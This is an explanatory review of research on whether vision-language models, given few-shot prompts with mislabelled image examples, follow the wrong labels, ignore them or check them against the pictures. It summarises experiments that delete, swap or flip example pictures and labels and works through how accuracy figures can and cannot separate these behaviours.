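# Whether multimodal models check few-shot labels against the image or follow mislabelled examples

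## Few-shot prompts with images and what a wrong label can reveal

A multimodal model, which many papers call a vision-language model, is an AI model that takes pictures and text together and answers in text. A user can set it a task by showing it a few *examples*, each a picture with a question and an answer, followed by a new picture with an unanswered question. The answer in each example is its *label*, and the new picture with its question is the *query*. Examples are also called "shots", so a prompt with a few examples is a few-shot prompt, and one with only the query is zero-shot.

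In *in-context learning*, examples in the prompt change a model's answers without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) gives three reasons people want this for images: labelled images are expensive, the images a system receives in use drift away from those it was trained on, and prompting requires no retraining.

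Nothing guarantees that the labels are true. Here is a short prompt with a mistake in its second line:

```
(photo of a beagle)       Question: Which animal is this?  Answer: dog
(photo of a tabby cat)    Question: Which animal is this?  Answer: dog
(photo of a Siamese cat)  Question: Which animal is this?  Answer: cat
(photo of a black cat)    Question: Which animal is this?  Answer:
```

A model might copy the mistake and answer "dog". It might ignore the labels and answer "cat" because the last picture shows a cat. Or it might check each label against its picture, disregard the mislabelled second example, and answer "cat" based on the other examples. The evidence is divided on which of these happens.

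Mistakes like this can get into prompts by accident. Someone with ten thousand photographs to sort may label a dozen by hand, put them in a prompt and have a model label the rest. One wrong label in the prompt can then lead to errors in thousands of pictures. Often the examples come from an existing collection. *TraceICL* (Yilmaz, Petrova and colleagues, 2026) points to annotation noise in collections gathered from users, such as VizWiz, a set of visual questions from blind people. *TecoPrompt* (2026) tests a training method on Food101N, a set of food pictures whose labels were collected from the web and include errors. Models now produce labels as well. *Human-Corrected Labels Learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that vision-language models label the pictures and that people correct only the cases on which the models disagree. This reduces the human work but leaves in place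 any error the models share.

### How the pictures get into the prompt

Software splits text into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and a language model represents each token as a list of numbers. A picture has to take the same form. A separate neural network, called a vision encoder, divides the picture into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each. A connector then converts these lists to the length the language model uses. Bordes, Pang and colleagues (2024) explain in *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* that developers often take an existing language model and encoder and train mainly the mapping between them, because this costs less than training everything from scratch.

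Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, then reduces these to 256 visual tokens by averaging, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a model that instead merges each 2 × 2 block of patch features into one token, so the number of tokens varies with the size of the image. In the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, the resulting vectors go into the model's input just as word vectors do, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

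The model receives each example's picture, question and label, in that order, as tokens in one long sequence that ends with the query. It processes the sequence from left to right using attention, a mechanism that weighs earlier parts of the input when the model works on a later part. In Gemma 3, the picture of the tabby in the prompt above would take up 256 tokens and its label perhaps one. The label comes after the picture, so the information needed to catch the mistake is already in the sequence when the model reaches the word "dog".

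Models differ in how much access later text has to earlier pictures. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) introduced an influential early model for few-shot prompts with pictures. According to the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), Flamingo turns each picture into 64 visual tokens and feeds them in through extra layers, leaving only a placeholder in the text at the picture's position. Each piece of text attends directly only to the picture just before it, and older pictures can influence it only through the text in between. The final answer therefore has no direct access to the tabby, although the label "dog" does. If a model of this design checks the label against the picture, it has to do so while processing that example.

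### Kinds of wrong label

*Flipped* labels consistently swap the correct answers, so every "yes" becomes "no" and every "no" becomes "yes", or every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat". In *From Introspection to Best Practices*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) flip the labels for questions such as "Are there two cats in the image?", so the label is "no" when there are two cats and "yes" when there are not. Flipped labels are false but still informative, because anyone who has grasped the rule can work out the correct answers from them.

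*Shuffled* labels carry no such information. The experimenter reassigns the labels at random among the examples. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* that this keeps the pictures and the format of the prompt but breaks the link between picture and answer. However, if $k$ different labels occur equally often, about one in $k$ will still be correct by chance. That is about half of the labels when the examples show cats and dogs, and about a sixth when they show six colours.

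The two manipulations can also be scored differently. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), a study of text-only models, counts the true answer as correct after random relabelling but the flipped answer as correct after flipping. Xu and colleagues flip the examples and still count the true answer as correct. On a yes/no task, a score of 20% under one convention is 80% under the other, so a figure for "accuracy with flipped labels" means little without knowing which answer was counted as correct.

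*Arbitrary* labels are invented or neutral names, such as "Class 1", that are neither true nor false of a picture. *VL-ICL Bench* (Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales, 2024) includes a task in which object categories have names like "dax" and "perpo". A model can't learn from training what a dax is, so it has to get the name from the examples. If it must write the name itself instead of choosing from a list, its chance of guessing correctly is practically zero.

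An experimenter can also corrupt only some of the labels. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, which uses only text, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) vary the share of correct labels from 0 to 100%. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) also use text-only models, but corrupt a single example among correct ones and vary its position. In ordinary image collections, a few errors among mostly correct labels are more likely than every label being flipped. *Unraveling Indirect In-Context Learning Using Influence Functions* (2025) simulates such errors by flipping a random share of the labels in a pool and then drawing the examples from it.

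### Following, ignoring and checking

A model *follows* wrong labels if it adopts them and gives the answer they imply for the query. It *ignores* them if it answers as though they were absent. It *checks* them if it compares each label with its image and discounts the labels that do not match.

A little notation makes the difference exact. Wang and colleagues write the examples as a set $D$ of triples, each consisting of a picture, a question and an answer, and the query as a picture and question without an answer. Call the query $q$, and let $p(A \mid q, D)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $A$ when the prompt contains the examples. Let $D_{\text{fit}}$ be those examples whose labels fit their pictures. Then

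- ignoring means $p(A \mid q, D) \approx p(A \mid q)$: the answer is what it would have been without examples;
- checking means $p(A \mid q, D) \approx p(A \mid q, D_{\text{fit}})$: the answer is what it would have been if someone had removed the bad examples beforehand;
- following means that the labels outside $D_{\text{fit}}$ pull the answer their way.

These are idealisations, and a model may well do different things on different queries. A model that ignores the labels may still score a little above its zero-shot level, because it can pick up the form of an answer (one word, lower case, no explanation) from the examples without learning anything about the pictures. Alayrac and colleagues reduce this problem by giving Flamingo two examples without their pictures in the condition they call zero-shot, so their "zero-shot" prompt still contains text examples.

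### What accuracy can and cannot show

A hypothetical model answers 90 of 100 yes/no queries correctly with no examples, and the true answer to half of the queries is "yes". In a second test, eight examples with flipped labels precede every query, and the model's answers are still scored against the truth.

A model that ignores the flipped labels still gets 90 of the 100 queries right. A model that follows them reads the images as well as before but reverses each answer, so it is right only on the ten queries it misread, an accuracy of 10%. A model that gets confused and guesses scores 50%, as does one that always answers "yes". Xu and colleagues likewise treat accuracy below 50% as the sign that a model has adopted the flipped rule.

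The table extends the example to other labels, on the assumption that examples do not alter how well the model reads a picture.

| Labels in the prompt | Following | Ignoring | Checking | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Shuffled | about 50% | 90% | about 90% | 50% |
| All flipped | 10% | 90% | about 90% | 50% |

The top row shows why wrong labels are useful. When the labels are true, a model gives the same answers whether it follows them, ignores them or checks them against the image, so a good score is consistent with all three. When the labels are flipped, the score for following them differs from the other two by 80 points.

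That gap depends on the model being good at the task to begin with. If $z$ is its zero-shot accuracy and it follows the flipped labels on a share $f$ of the queries, chosen without regard to difficulty, and ignores them on the rest, its accuracy is

$$a = (1-f)\,z + f\,(1-z) = z - f\,(2z-1).$$

With $z = 0.9$ this is $0.9 - 0.8f$. With $z = 0.6$, the scores for ignoring the labels and following them differ by only 20 points. With $z = 0.5$ they are the same, so flipping the labels cannot distinguish the two behaviours if the model cannot do the task at all. A score of 50% is also ambiguous, because it can come from guessing or from a model that follows the labels on half of the queries and ignores them on the other half.

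The columns for ignoring and checking agree in every row, so the scores cannot distinguish the two behaviours. When every label is flipped, no example has a label that fits, so $D_{\text{fit}}$ is empty. A model that checks discards all eight examples and answers as it would have without them, which is also what a model that ignores them does. In the other rows, some or all of the examples pass the check, but they add little because the model could already do the task. (A model might also compare the labels with the pictures, find that all of them are reversed, and reverse its own answer to match. It would score 10% and count as following here, because it did not discount the labels.) A score of 90% with flipped labels therefore rules out wholesale following, but it does not show that the model noticed the labels were wrong.

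### Measurements that could separate checking from ignoring

The most direct test is to ask the model, after the examples, a question such as "Does the label of the second example match its picture?" The experimenter must also ask about correct labels, since a model that calls every label wrong would otherwise get a perfect score. Because the question directs the model to compare the label with the picture, a good result shows only that the model can make the comparison, not that it does so when the query is about a black cat and doesn't mention the labels.

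Another source of evidence is the text that many models can write before they answer, often called reasoning or thinking. Wang and colleagues switch this mode off by default and run it separately as a comparison. Using it to study wrong labels would mean switching it on and checking the text for remarks about labels that do not fit. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) uses a more structured design, in which models classify pictures with the help of a few labelled ones under several instructions. One instruction is to give only the label, and another is to give a short explanation based only on visible evidence. Under the strictest, the model must use the labelled examples to state conditions for belonging to each category, and list what it observes in the query. In the prompt above, a written condition for "dog" loose enough to include the tabby would suggest that the wrong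 label had influenced the model. But a model can leave out of its explanation whatever determined its answer, and a request to explain, like a direct question, may lead the model to compare labels with images when it otherwise would not have.

Researchers can also keep using plain answers but change the task so that a model can't succeed without using the labels. The categories must be ones the model can learn only from the examples. For example, a prompt could show four pictures each of two unfamiliar kinds of object, a "dax" and a "perpo", and ask which name applies to a ninth picture. A model that ignores the labels gets 50%, because nothing else connects either name with either object. If one picture of each kind is then mislabelled, each name still appears four times, so the model can't do better by repeating the more common name. Wang and colleagues balance their labels for a similar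 reason.

To test whether the model discounts the two mislabelled examples, we can compare its performance on this prompt with its performance on the same prompt without them. It should do equally well on both if it discounts them, and worse when they are included if they influence it. Jiao and colleagues set out conditions for such tests with text, and these would also suit tests with images: the model should be at chance without examples, the correct examples should clearly outnumber the corrupted ones, and each example should be independent of the others and carry equal weight as evidence.

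*Retrieved Images as Visual Thought* (2026) points out that the dax-and-perpo task in *VL-ICL Bench* pairs invented names with pictures that are not new. The pictures derive from ImageNet, a standard collection that models may well have been trained on, and a model that can already tell the two kinds of object apart only needs to attach the names. Rostami avoids this problem by using computer-generated concepts whose answers a model cannot recall from training. Rostami also shuffles labels as a control, to distinguish a model that learns from its examples from one that is merely robust to them.

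It is harder to define what counts as checking an invented name. The picture of a tabby is enough to show that "dog" is wrong, but the only evidence against a misplaced "dax" is the other examples. A model that follows the majority label among similar-looking pictures may therefore do as well as one that identifies the error, and distinguishing the two would require the direct question or the written reasoning.

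## The view that models copy the text of the examples and barely use their pictures

The text of a few-shot prompt is enough to show a model how long an answer should be, which words count as answers and which of them come up most often. Some researchers hold that multimodal models learn little else from the examples. If they are right, a model given the prompt with the tabby labelled "dog" never compares that label with the photo, and the label can do harm only by making "dog" look like a common or recent answer.

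### Experiments that remove the pictures

The main early source for this view is *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?* by Chen, Han and colleagues (2023), which the computer-vision conference WACV published in 2025. They worked mostly with OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS, two open reproductions of Flamingo with up to nine billion weights, and put between 4 and 32 randomly chosen examples in the prompt. They kept the example text but deleted the pictures in some runs and replaced them with plain white images in others.

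Chen and colleagues report that deleting the example pictures or replacing them with white ones did little harm in question answering. With 32 examples, the largest OpenFlamingo scored 52.7% on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs. It scored 53.2% without the example pictures and 52.1% with white ones. IDEFICS scored 57.2% with the original pictures and lost about two points with either change. Deleting the picture that the query asked about lowered OpenFlamingo's score to 37.7%.

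Corrupting the text did far more damage. When random English words replaced the answers, both models scored 0%. When unrelated questions replaced the original ones, OpenFlamingo scored 20.0% and IDEFICS 39.5%. Chen and colleagues also tested mislabelled examples by replacing each answer with one that belonged to the same question about a different picture, so that "How many books are there?" might have the answer 5 beside a photo of three books. OpenFlamingo lost under two points (50.9%) and IDEFICS almost nothing (57.0%). Their explanation is that "5" is still a number, so the example still shows what kind of answer the question calls for. The 0% scores fit this explanation too. A model that ignored its examples would have answered normally despite the random words, so these models do take something from the labels, and it appears to be a vocabulary.

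Chen and colleagues trace the neglect of pictures to Flamingo's design, which OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS share. In that design, the example pictures can affect the query only through the examples' text, and they argue that little information from the pictures gets through. When they hid the example pictures inside the model, its final internal state had a cosine similarity of about 90% with the usual one, meaning that the two pointed in nearly the same direction. Hiding the query's picture changed the state much more. But the design can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen-VL doesn't have this restriction and still scored 74.0% on VQAv2 with four examples that included their pictures and 75.6% with the pictures left out.

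One reason for caution is that examples barely improve scores on VQAv2. The smallest OpenFlamingo scored 43.5% with no examples and 45.6% with 32, so removing the examples' pictures was unlikely to lower its score much.

### Voting and copying

In *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024) mainly tested the nine-billion-parameter IDEFICS on twelve datasets. They gave it no instructions beyond the examples, which makes the form of the answers matter a great deal. On VQAv2, IDEFICS scored 6.7% without examples and 53.3% with four. It still scored 52.3% when the pictures were removed from those four examples, so the text of the examples alone provided about 98% of the improvement.

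They also studied a common way of choosing examples, in which software searches a labelled collection for the items most similar to the query. This helped most in classification. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, IDEFICS scored 51.2% with 32 random examples and 77.2% with 32 similar ones. To find out whether it had learned anything from them, Baldassini and colleagues compared it with a simple vote that involves no language model. Each example $i$ votes for its own label $R_i$, and its vote weighs more the higher its similarity $S_{iq}$ to the query:

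$$\hat{R} = \arg\max_R \sum_{i:\,R_i = R} e^{S_{iq}}.$$

The vote scored 80.8%. On ImageNet it scored 78.9% against the model's 76.0%. On these tasks, IDEFICS did slightly worse than a tally of the labels in its prompt. On VQAv2 the vote scored 42.3% against the model's 57.0%, presumably because the right answer to an open question is often missing from the examples.

A model that scores the same as a majority vote over the example labels may not be counting labels. A stricter test is to make both labels in a two-way task equally common, so that counting them gives no answer. Baldassini and colleagues did this with a task that involved judging the sentiment of sentences shown as pictures. With four similar examples, balancing the labels cut accuracy from 75.8% to 61.5%, not far above the 56.4% for random examples. With 32 similar examples, it made almost no difference (80.2% and 80.3%). Label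 frequency seems to matter most when there are few examples.

Copying is easier to observe, because the output either repeats an example's answer or doesn't. When the examples were similar to the query, IDEFICS repeated the last example's answer word for word on about 12% of questions, excluding yes/no answers. In captioning, the rate was 24% with four examples and 4% with 32. The last example was normally the most similar one, so Baldassini and colleagues reversed the order. The model then copied the last answer less often, but still favoured recent answers over those from the most similar examples. With random examples, exact copies were extremely rare.

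The main exception to this view, found in the same experiments, is that pictures matter in classification and captioning, where each example contains only a picture and a label or caption, with no question. Deleting the pictures lowered IDEFICS's score on CIFAR-100 from 51.2% to 40.6%, about the same as its score with no examples. On this account, models rely mainly on text when the prompt contains enough of it.

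### Evidence from later models

In *Mimicking or Reasoning* (June 2025), Huang, Zhu and colleagues asked whether the successors of OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS, both from 2023, get more out of examples. They first drew the examples from a different dataset than the query, for instance questions about text in pictures before a query that calls for general knowledge. With examples from the query's own dataset, OpenFlamingo improved steadily as the number of examples grew. With examples from elsewhere, it improved little or not at all, although every label was correct. Huang and colleagues attribute this to answer format, because the scoring required an exact match and OpenFlamingo lost points for right answers that used two words where the dataset expected one. They suspect that it learned only formatting from the examples.

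They then tested newer models from 3 to 72 billion weights, along with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Examples seldom helped. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 85.4% on TextVQA with no examples and 84.8% with the best number of examples between one and eight. The 72-billion-weight version went from 91.4% to 91.2% on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that need common sense. Llama-3.2-11B was an exception, rising from 20.1% to 44.0% on OK-VQA, which scores answers by matching their wording. On ScienceQA, where another language model judged the answers, Llama gained less than half a point. This is the pattern we would expect if examples mostly teach the form of an answer. However, a model can do all of these tasks from the query alone, and Huang and colleagues themselves separate them from tasks that make no sense without examples.

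*What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) tests captioning in seven models with four to nine billion weights, using three collections of pictures. Each example paired a picture similar to the query picture with a caption written by a person. Most of the models did about as well when black images replaced the example pictures. When the pictures were deleted, the LLaVA models improved, but the base version of Idefics2 did much worse, especially with few examples. Dos Santos and colleagues suggest that Idefics2 probably did worse because it had trained on documents in which pictures and text alternate, so examples with only captions were unfamiliar. Replacing the pictures with black images is therefore a fairer test than deleting them.

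They also mapped the attention of five of the models. With five examples in the prompt, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave paid hardly any attention to the example pictures, and the base Idefics2 attended mainly to the captions in its middle and final layers. Both results fit the view that models rely on the text. But one version of InstructBLIP attended mainly to the pictures and little to the captions, and it still did better on two of the three collections when the example pictures were black, so a model can evidently attend to a picture without getting anything useful from it.

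Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Make LVLMs Focus*, compared models' attention when they answered correctly and when they answered incorrectly. They gave LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Idefics2-8B prompts with three examples and kept 5,000 that one model answered correctly and the other incorrectly. They drew boxes by hand around whatever each example's text referred to in its picture, then measured how well the most-attended fifth of the picture overlapped with the boxes. The overlap was greater for correct answers, most clearly in layers 2 to 4. In a second experiment, only one of the three examples was relevant to the query. From about layer 10, that example contributed more to the answer when the answer was correct. Earlier examples scored lower on both measures.

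So these models only partly neglect the example pictures, and they sometimes attend to the right part of one. Li and colleagues also built a method that strengthens attention to relevant parts of the prompt, which raised accuracy by an average of 2.96 points across four models and seven benchmarks. The method also strengthens attention to the query's own picture, so the gain may not come from the examples.

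All of these experiments use familiar tasks, a weakness they share with the VQAv2 results. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context* that such tasks conceal what they call text imitation, because a model can write a good caption by using the query and copying the style of the examples. Their alternative, TrueMICL, consists of tasks that a model can't solve without the example pictures. In one, each example shows a clock and a number, and the model has to work out that the number is the product of the two numbers the hands point to.

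*Watch and Learn* (Shabtay, Yehudai et al., 2026) tested the newer Qwen3-VL-8B on two TrueMICL tasks. The model scored 78.3% when the question hinted at the task, for example by asking for the mathematical result of a blue and a red number, and 44.8% when it was given only a general instruction to look at the examples. It was almost perfect when the examples came as text, or when it first wrote out what the pictures showed. It could therefore read the pictures and infer the rule from text, but it didn't reliably infer the rule directly from the pictures. Training seems to be part of the cause. After fine-tuning on about 23,600 puzzles whose rule appeared only in the examples, the model's average over 11 tasks rose from 62.3% to 77.4%.

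Whether current models genuinely learn from example pictures remains contested, according to Wang and colleagues.

### What copying and voting predict for wrong labels

Suppose the query and eight similar examples all show cats, so a correct example label is also the right answer to the query, and the wrong labels fall at random positions. One hypothetical model always copies the last label. Another gives the most common label and guesses when there is a tie. A third learns only the form of an answer from the examples, then classifies the query's picture with the 90% accuracy assumed earlier.

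| Wrong labels | Copies the last label | Gives the most common label | Learns only the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| One of eight | 87.5% | 100% | 90% |
| Four of eight | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| All eight | 0% | 0% | 90% |

Voting protects fully against a few errors but not at all against many, while accuracy under copying falls in proportion to the number of errors. The bottom right entry is correct only if the model still treats "cat" as a possible answer when every label in the prompt is "dog".

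If the examples are instead random, say four cats and four dogs, copying the last label is right half of the time, whether or not the labels are correct. A plain vote among the labels ties both when all eight are correct and when all eight are flipped. If just one cat is labelled "dog", the vote is five to three for "dog" on every query. That is right for dogs and wrong for cats, so the score on a balanced set of queries stays at 50% even though the answers have changed.

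Prompts that ask the same question throughout and put the labels in random order can test the strongest form of this view, that models use only the text. Shuffling the labels leaves the text of these prompts statistically the same, so a model that uses only the text must score the same with correct and shuffled labels, and any reliable difference must come from the pictures.

Real models mix these strategies. If IDEFICS copies the last answer on 12% of questions and otherwise disregards the labels, one wrong label in the last position lowers accuracy by at most 12 points. If the wrong label is placed at random among eight examples, the average drop is at most 1.5 points. An effect of that size could easily go unnoticed in an overall accuracy figure.

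Huang and colleagues were testing something else, but in part of their study the models wrote the reasoning and answers for the examples themselves, so some of the examples were wrong. Removing the wrong ones changed the accuracy of one model, VL-Rethinker-7B, by less than 0.7 points in either direction on all three datasets. On the hardest dataset, it answers about 68% of queries correctly. If it was about as accurate on the examples, nearly a third of them had wrong answers, and those had almost no effect on its accuracy. But it scores 67.9% on that dataset without examples, so it didn't need them to reach that accuracy.

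### Missing pictures and contradictory pictures

Removing the pictures from the examples tests whether the model needs them, but not how it handles a picture that contradicts its label. If a photo of a tabby is labelled "dog", removing the photo also removes the conflict. A person who knows cats and dogs could do the task without the example photos, but would still notice the wrong label if the photos were there.

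Chen, Han and colleagues swapped the examples' answers and kept the pictures in the prompt, which comes closer to testing whether a model checks the answers against the pictures. But IDEFICS could answer most of those queries about as well from the query's picture, regardless of the examples' answers. We would expect its score of 57.0% whether it never compared the answers with the pictures or compared them and disregarded the wrong ones.

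Baldassini and colleagues ran a more telling comparison. In one condition they deleted the example pictures, and in another they replaced each one with a random picture from the same dataset, so that most labels no longer fitted. The text was of the same kind in both conditions. The table gives their results for 32 randomly chosen examples. Captions are scored by CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions and can exceed 100; the other figures are percentages.

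| Model and task | No examples | Correct pictures | Pictures deleted | Random pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS, VQAv2 questions | 6.7 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| IDEFICS, CIFAR-100 categories | 40.0 | 51.2 | 40.6 | 4.8 |
| IDEFICS, ImageNet categories | 17.0 | 25.8 | 17.8 | 3.0 |
| IDEFICS, MS-COCO captions | 38.9 | 104.6 | 82.9 | 29.6 |
| OpenFlamingo, ImageNet categories | not given | 16.1 | 16.4 | 5.2 |

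In question answering, a random picture does no more harm than a missing one, as the text view predicts. The other tasks don't fit that view. The clearest case is OpenFlamingo on ImageNet, where deleting the pictures made no difference but mismatching them cut accuracy by two thirds. Someone who ran only the deletion test would have concluded that the pictures had no influence.

The captioning results of Chen, Han and colleagues suggest that not just any uninformative picture would have this effect. With 32 examples, IDEFICS scored 105.6 normally, 96.8 with white pictures, and 53.4 when real pictures were paired with captions from other pictures. OpenFlamingo's score hardly changed with the swapped captions (99.7 against 100.5), so its response to a mismatch depends on the task.

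These drops show that the pictures had an influence, but they don't fit a model that checks its labels. If IDEFICS had checked them, it would have discarded nearly all of the mismatched CIFAR-100 examples and scored about 40%, as it did without examples, but it scored 4.8%. In captioning, Baldassini and colleagues found that with random pictures the model overused the most frequent words and phrases of the example captions, as if it had switched to a generic mode.

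Their experiments with similar examples give stronger evidence of this. In one condition, they took 32 labels from pictures similar to the query but paired them with random pictures, and IDEFICS scored 72.2% on CIFAR-100. In another, they kept the 32 similar pictures but paired them with random labels, and it scored 1.7%. Most labels were wrong for their pictures in both conditions, so a model that checked labels against pictures would have scored around 40% each time. Instead, the score depended on whether the labels suited the query, which shows that at least this model from 2023 followed the labels.

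The best evidence on a recent model comes from the TrueMICL tasks. Shabtay and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B four examples and a general instruction, and it averaged 66.6% over five tasks. Shuffling the answers among the examples lowered its accuracy by 30.9 points to 35.7%, close to the 32.4% it scored with no examples. A model that used only the text would have lost nothing. Qwen3-VL-8B might have detected the mismatches, or it might have had no consistent rule to apply. When the examples were correct but illustrated a different rule, accuracy fell to 16.4%, about half its score without examples.

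## The view that models answer from the picture and prior knowledge despite wrong labels

Shuffled answers hurt Qwen3-VL-8B on puzzles that it couldn't solve without examples. Models can do most everyday tasks without examples, though. A model that learned to recognise cats in training can name the cat in a photo even if the prompt mislabels other animals. Some researchers therefore expect wrong labels to change little on familiar tasks. They think the examples show the model which task to do, while the answer comes from the query's picture and the model's *priors*, the expectations it acquired in training.

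### Random labels in text-only prompts

The idea comes from work on text-only models. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min and colleagues tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion weights on 26 datasets, each with a fixed set of possible answers. They ran every model with both a direct method, which computes the probability of each label given the text, and a channel method, which computes the probability of the text given each label. Each prompt held 16 examples, with either correct labels or labels drawn at random from the task's possible answers.

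Random labels lowered the scores of nearly all the models by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks. Some random labels are correct by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. MetaICL, a model with extra training in learning from examples, kept 92% of the benefit of examples in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J, with six billion weights, kept 97% in multiple choice. In classification it lost nearly ten points but still did better than with no examples.

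Other changes lowered scores more. When random English words replaced the labels, models using the direct method scored 5 to 16 points lower than with random labels from the right set. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Min and colleagues conclude that a model already associates a favourable review with the word "positive", and that the examples mainly help it find this association.

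### Averages that hide large effects

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) replied in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* that the averages conceal large differences between tasks. They varied the percentage $s$ of correct labels in the prompt, measured the accuracy $y$, and fitted a straight line:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s.$$

The slope $\beta_1$, which they call sensitivity, is the number of points accuracy falls for each point that label correctness falls. Across 17 classification datasets it was 0.309, so a prompt with only wrong labels would lower accuracy by about 31 points compared with one with only correct labels. Individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. The highest value came from a hate-speech dataset, on which GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between correct and entirely wrong labels. A model that is 90% accurate on a two-way task and follows flipped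 labels completely would show the same gap.

A model that never reads the posts might also produce this gap. Suppose nine tenths of the posts in a dataset are harmless. Reversing every label makes "hate" the most common label in the prompt, so the accuracy of a model that always gives the most common label falls from 90% to 10%. Yoo and colleagues suspected a similar effect, so they balanced the labels in several imbalanced datasets. Sensitivity fell but was still 0.189 for one model and 0.308 for GPT-J, so label frequency explains only part of the sensitivity.

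*In-Context Fixation* (2026) measures how strongly a repeated label can influence text-only models. When all eight examples carried the same misleading label, six models answered at most 12% of queries correctly, compared with 51 to 86% when the labels were shuffled. Qwen3-8B answered 42% correctly with seven misleading labels and 0% with eight. Prior knowledge may therefore protect a model from wrong labels only when the right answer appears somewhere in the prompt.

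Low sensitivity can also mislead, because a model that is guessing has no accuracy to lose. Yoo and colleagues found that most tasks with sensitivity below 0.1 were ones the models could barely do even with correct labels. Min and colleagues themselves note that several models using the direct method hardly beat guessing on many of their classification datasets. Averaging over such tasks makes wrong labels look less harmful than they are.

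In the reply's experiments, prompts that described the task more fully were less sensitive to wrong labels, and this result does favour the view. Visual questions usually describe their task completely. "Are there two cats in the image?" is clear without an example, so we might expect labels to matter less there than in a bare list of sentences and categories.

### Changing the pictures and answers separately

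Xu and colleagues studied these questions in multimodal models. They chose six open models that had been through *pretraining*, the long first stage of training on large collections of text and pictures, but not *instruction tuning*, later training on tasks phrased as instructions. These models were therefore less likely to have already been trained on the test tasks. The six models, which have 4 to 80 billion weights, were two sizes of OpenFlamingo, three versions of IDEFICS, and Emu1. For comparison, the researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is instruction-tuned.

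In one series of tests, Xu and colleagues used four examples per prompt and changed one part of the examples at a time. They removed the pictures, blanked them, added noise to them, replaced them with random ones, or rearranged them among the examples. In other runs they removed, replaced or rearranged the questions or the answers. Most of the main results come from the largest IDEFICS model.

On pictures in unusual styles and on medical images, no change to the example pictures lowered accuracy much, even permuting them, which leaves most answers beside the wrong picture. Permuting the answers lowered accuracy far more on some tasks. On Slake-VQA, a set of questions about radiology images, accuracy fell below the zero-shot level.

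Swapping pictures between examples and swapping answers both pair answers with the wrong pictures, but only swapping answers also pairs them with the wrong questions. A question about which organ is visible may then have "yes" as its answer, whereas it still has an organ as its answer when the pictures are swapped. The contrast suggests that an answer of the wrong kind hurts the model, while an answer of the right kind that is wrong for the picture has little effect. On a third medical task, which uses photos of skin lesions, neither pictures nor text mattered much.

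The exception was key information extraction, where the model must find a named entry in a picture full of text and write out its value. The largest IDEFICS got at most 3 of 200 queries right, so Xu and colleagues used the newer IDEFICS2-8B, which got 30 right with four examples. Removing or replacing the example pictures lowered its accuracy, sometimes to far below the zero-shot level, and wrong answers in the examples also lowered it a lot. Noise in the pictures made hardly any difference.

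A model that relied only on the query's picture would have kept its zero-shot score. Perhaps an example whose answer appears nowhere in its picture no longer shows the model that the task is to read text in the image. But there were only 30 correct answers to begin with, so a few queries either way change the score a lot.

### Flipped labels for questions about pictures

Xu and colleagues ran the flipped-label test on AMBER, a benchmark of yes/no questions about which objects a picture contains, what they look like and how they relate to one another. Each prompt had eight examples with reversed answers. Each model answered 500 queries, and the true answer counted as correct.

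The outcome depended on how the examples were chosen. With random examples, or examples whose pictures resembled the query's, none of the seven models reversed its answers. When the examples' questions were worded like the query's, all six open models scored well below 50%, but GPT-4o gave factual answers throughout.

The result with random examples is the most direct support for this view from a test with pictures, because eight false labels in a row did not reverse the answers. But by the formula from the first section, a model that beats guessing without examples falls below the 50% threshold only if it follows the labels on more than half of the queries. A model that starts at 90% accuracy and follows the labels on 40% of queries would score 58%, and would still count as not having flipped.

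### Why similar wording reversed the answers

Xu and colleagues suspect that models pick up the rule behind flipped labels mainly from text, which would make examples with similar text the most effective. A simpler possibility is that a model can copy an answer without using any picture if the examples contain the same question as the query.

Suppose that the examples and the query all ask "Is the grass green in this image?" and that the true answer is "yes" for a share $p$ of the pictures. After flipping, an example carries the label "no" with probability $p$. A model that copies one of these labels is right if the query's true answer is "yes" and the copied label is "yes", or if both are "no". If the pictures are independent, its accuracy is

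$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.9$ this is 18%, which is well below 50% and looks like the score of a model that has learned to reverse its answers. The most common of eight such labels is almost always "no", so a model that gives the majority label would score about 10%. Random examples have different questions, and their labels give little information about the answer to this one, so a model that copies them would score about 50% if "yes" and "no" are equally common.

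The order of the examples may have added to the effect. Xu and colleagues put the most similar example right before the query, and earlier experiments with IDEFICS had shown that models favour recent answers when they copy.

A fairer test would use repeated questions whose true answer is "yes" for exactly half of the pictures. Copying would then give 50% accuracy, and a model could score well below that only by reading the query's picture and giving the opposite answer.

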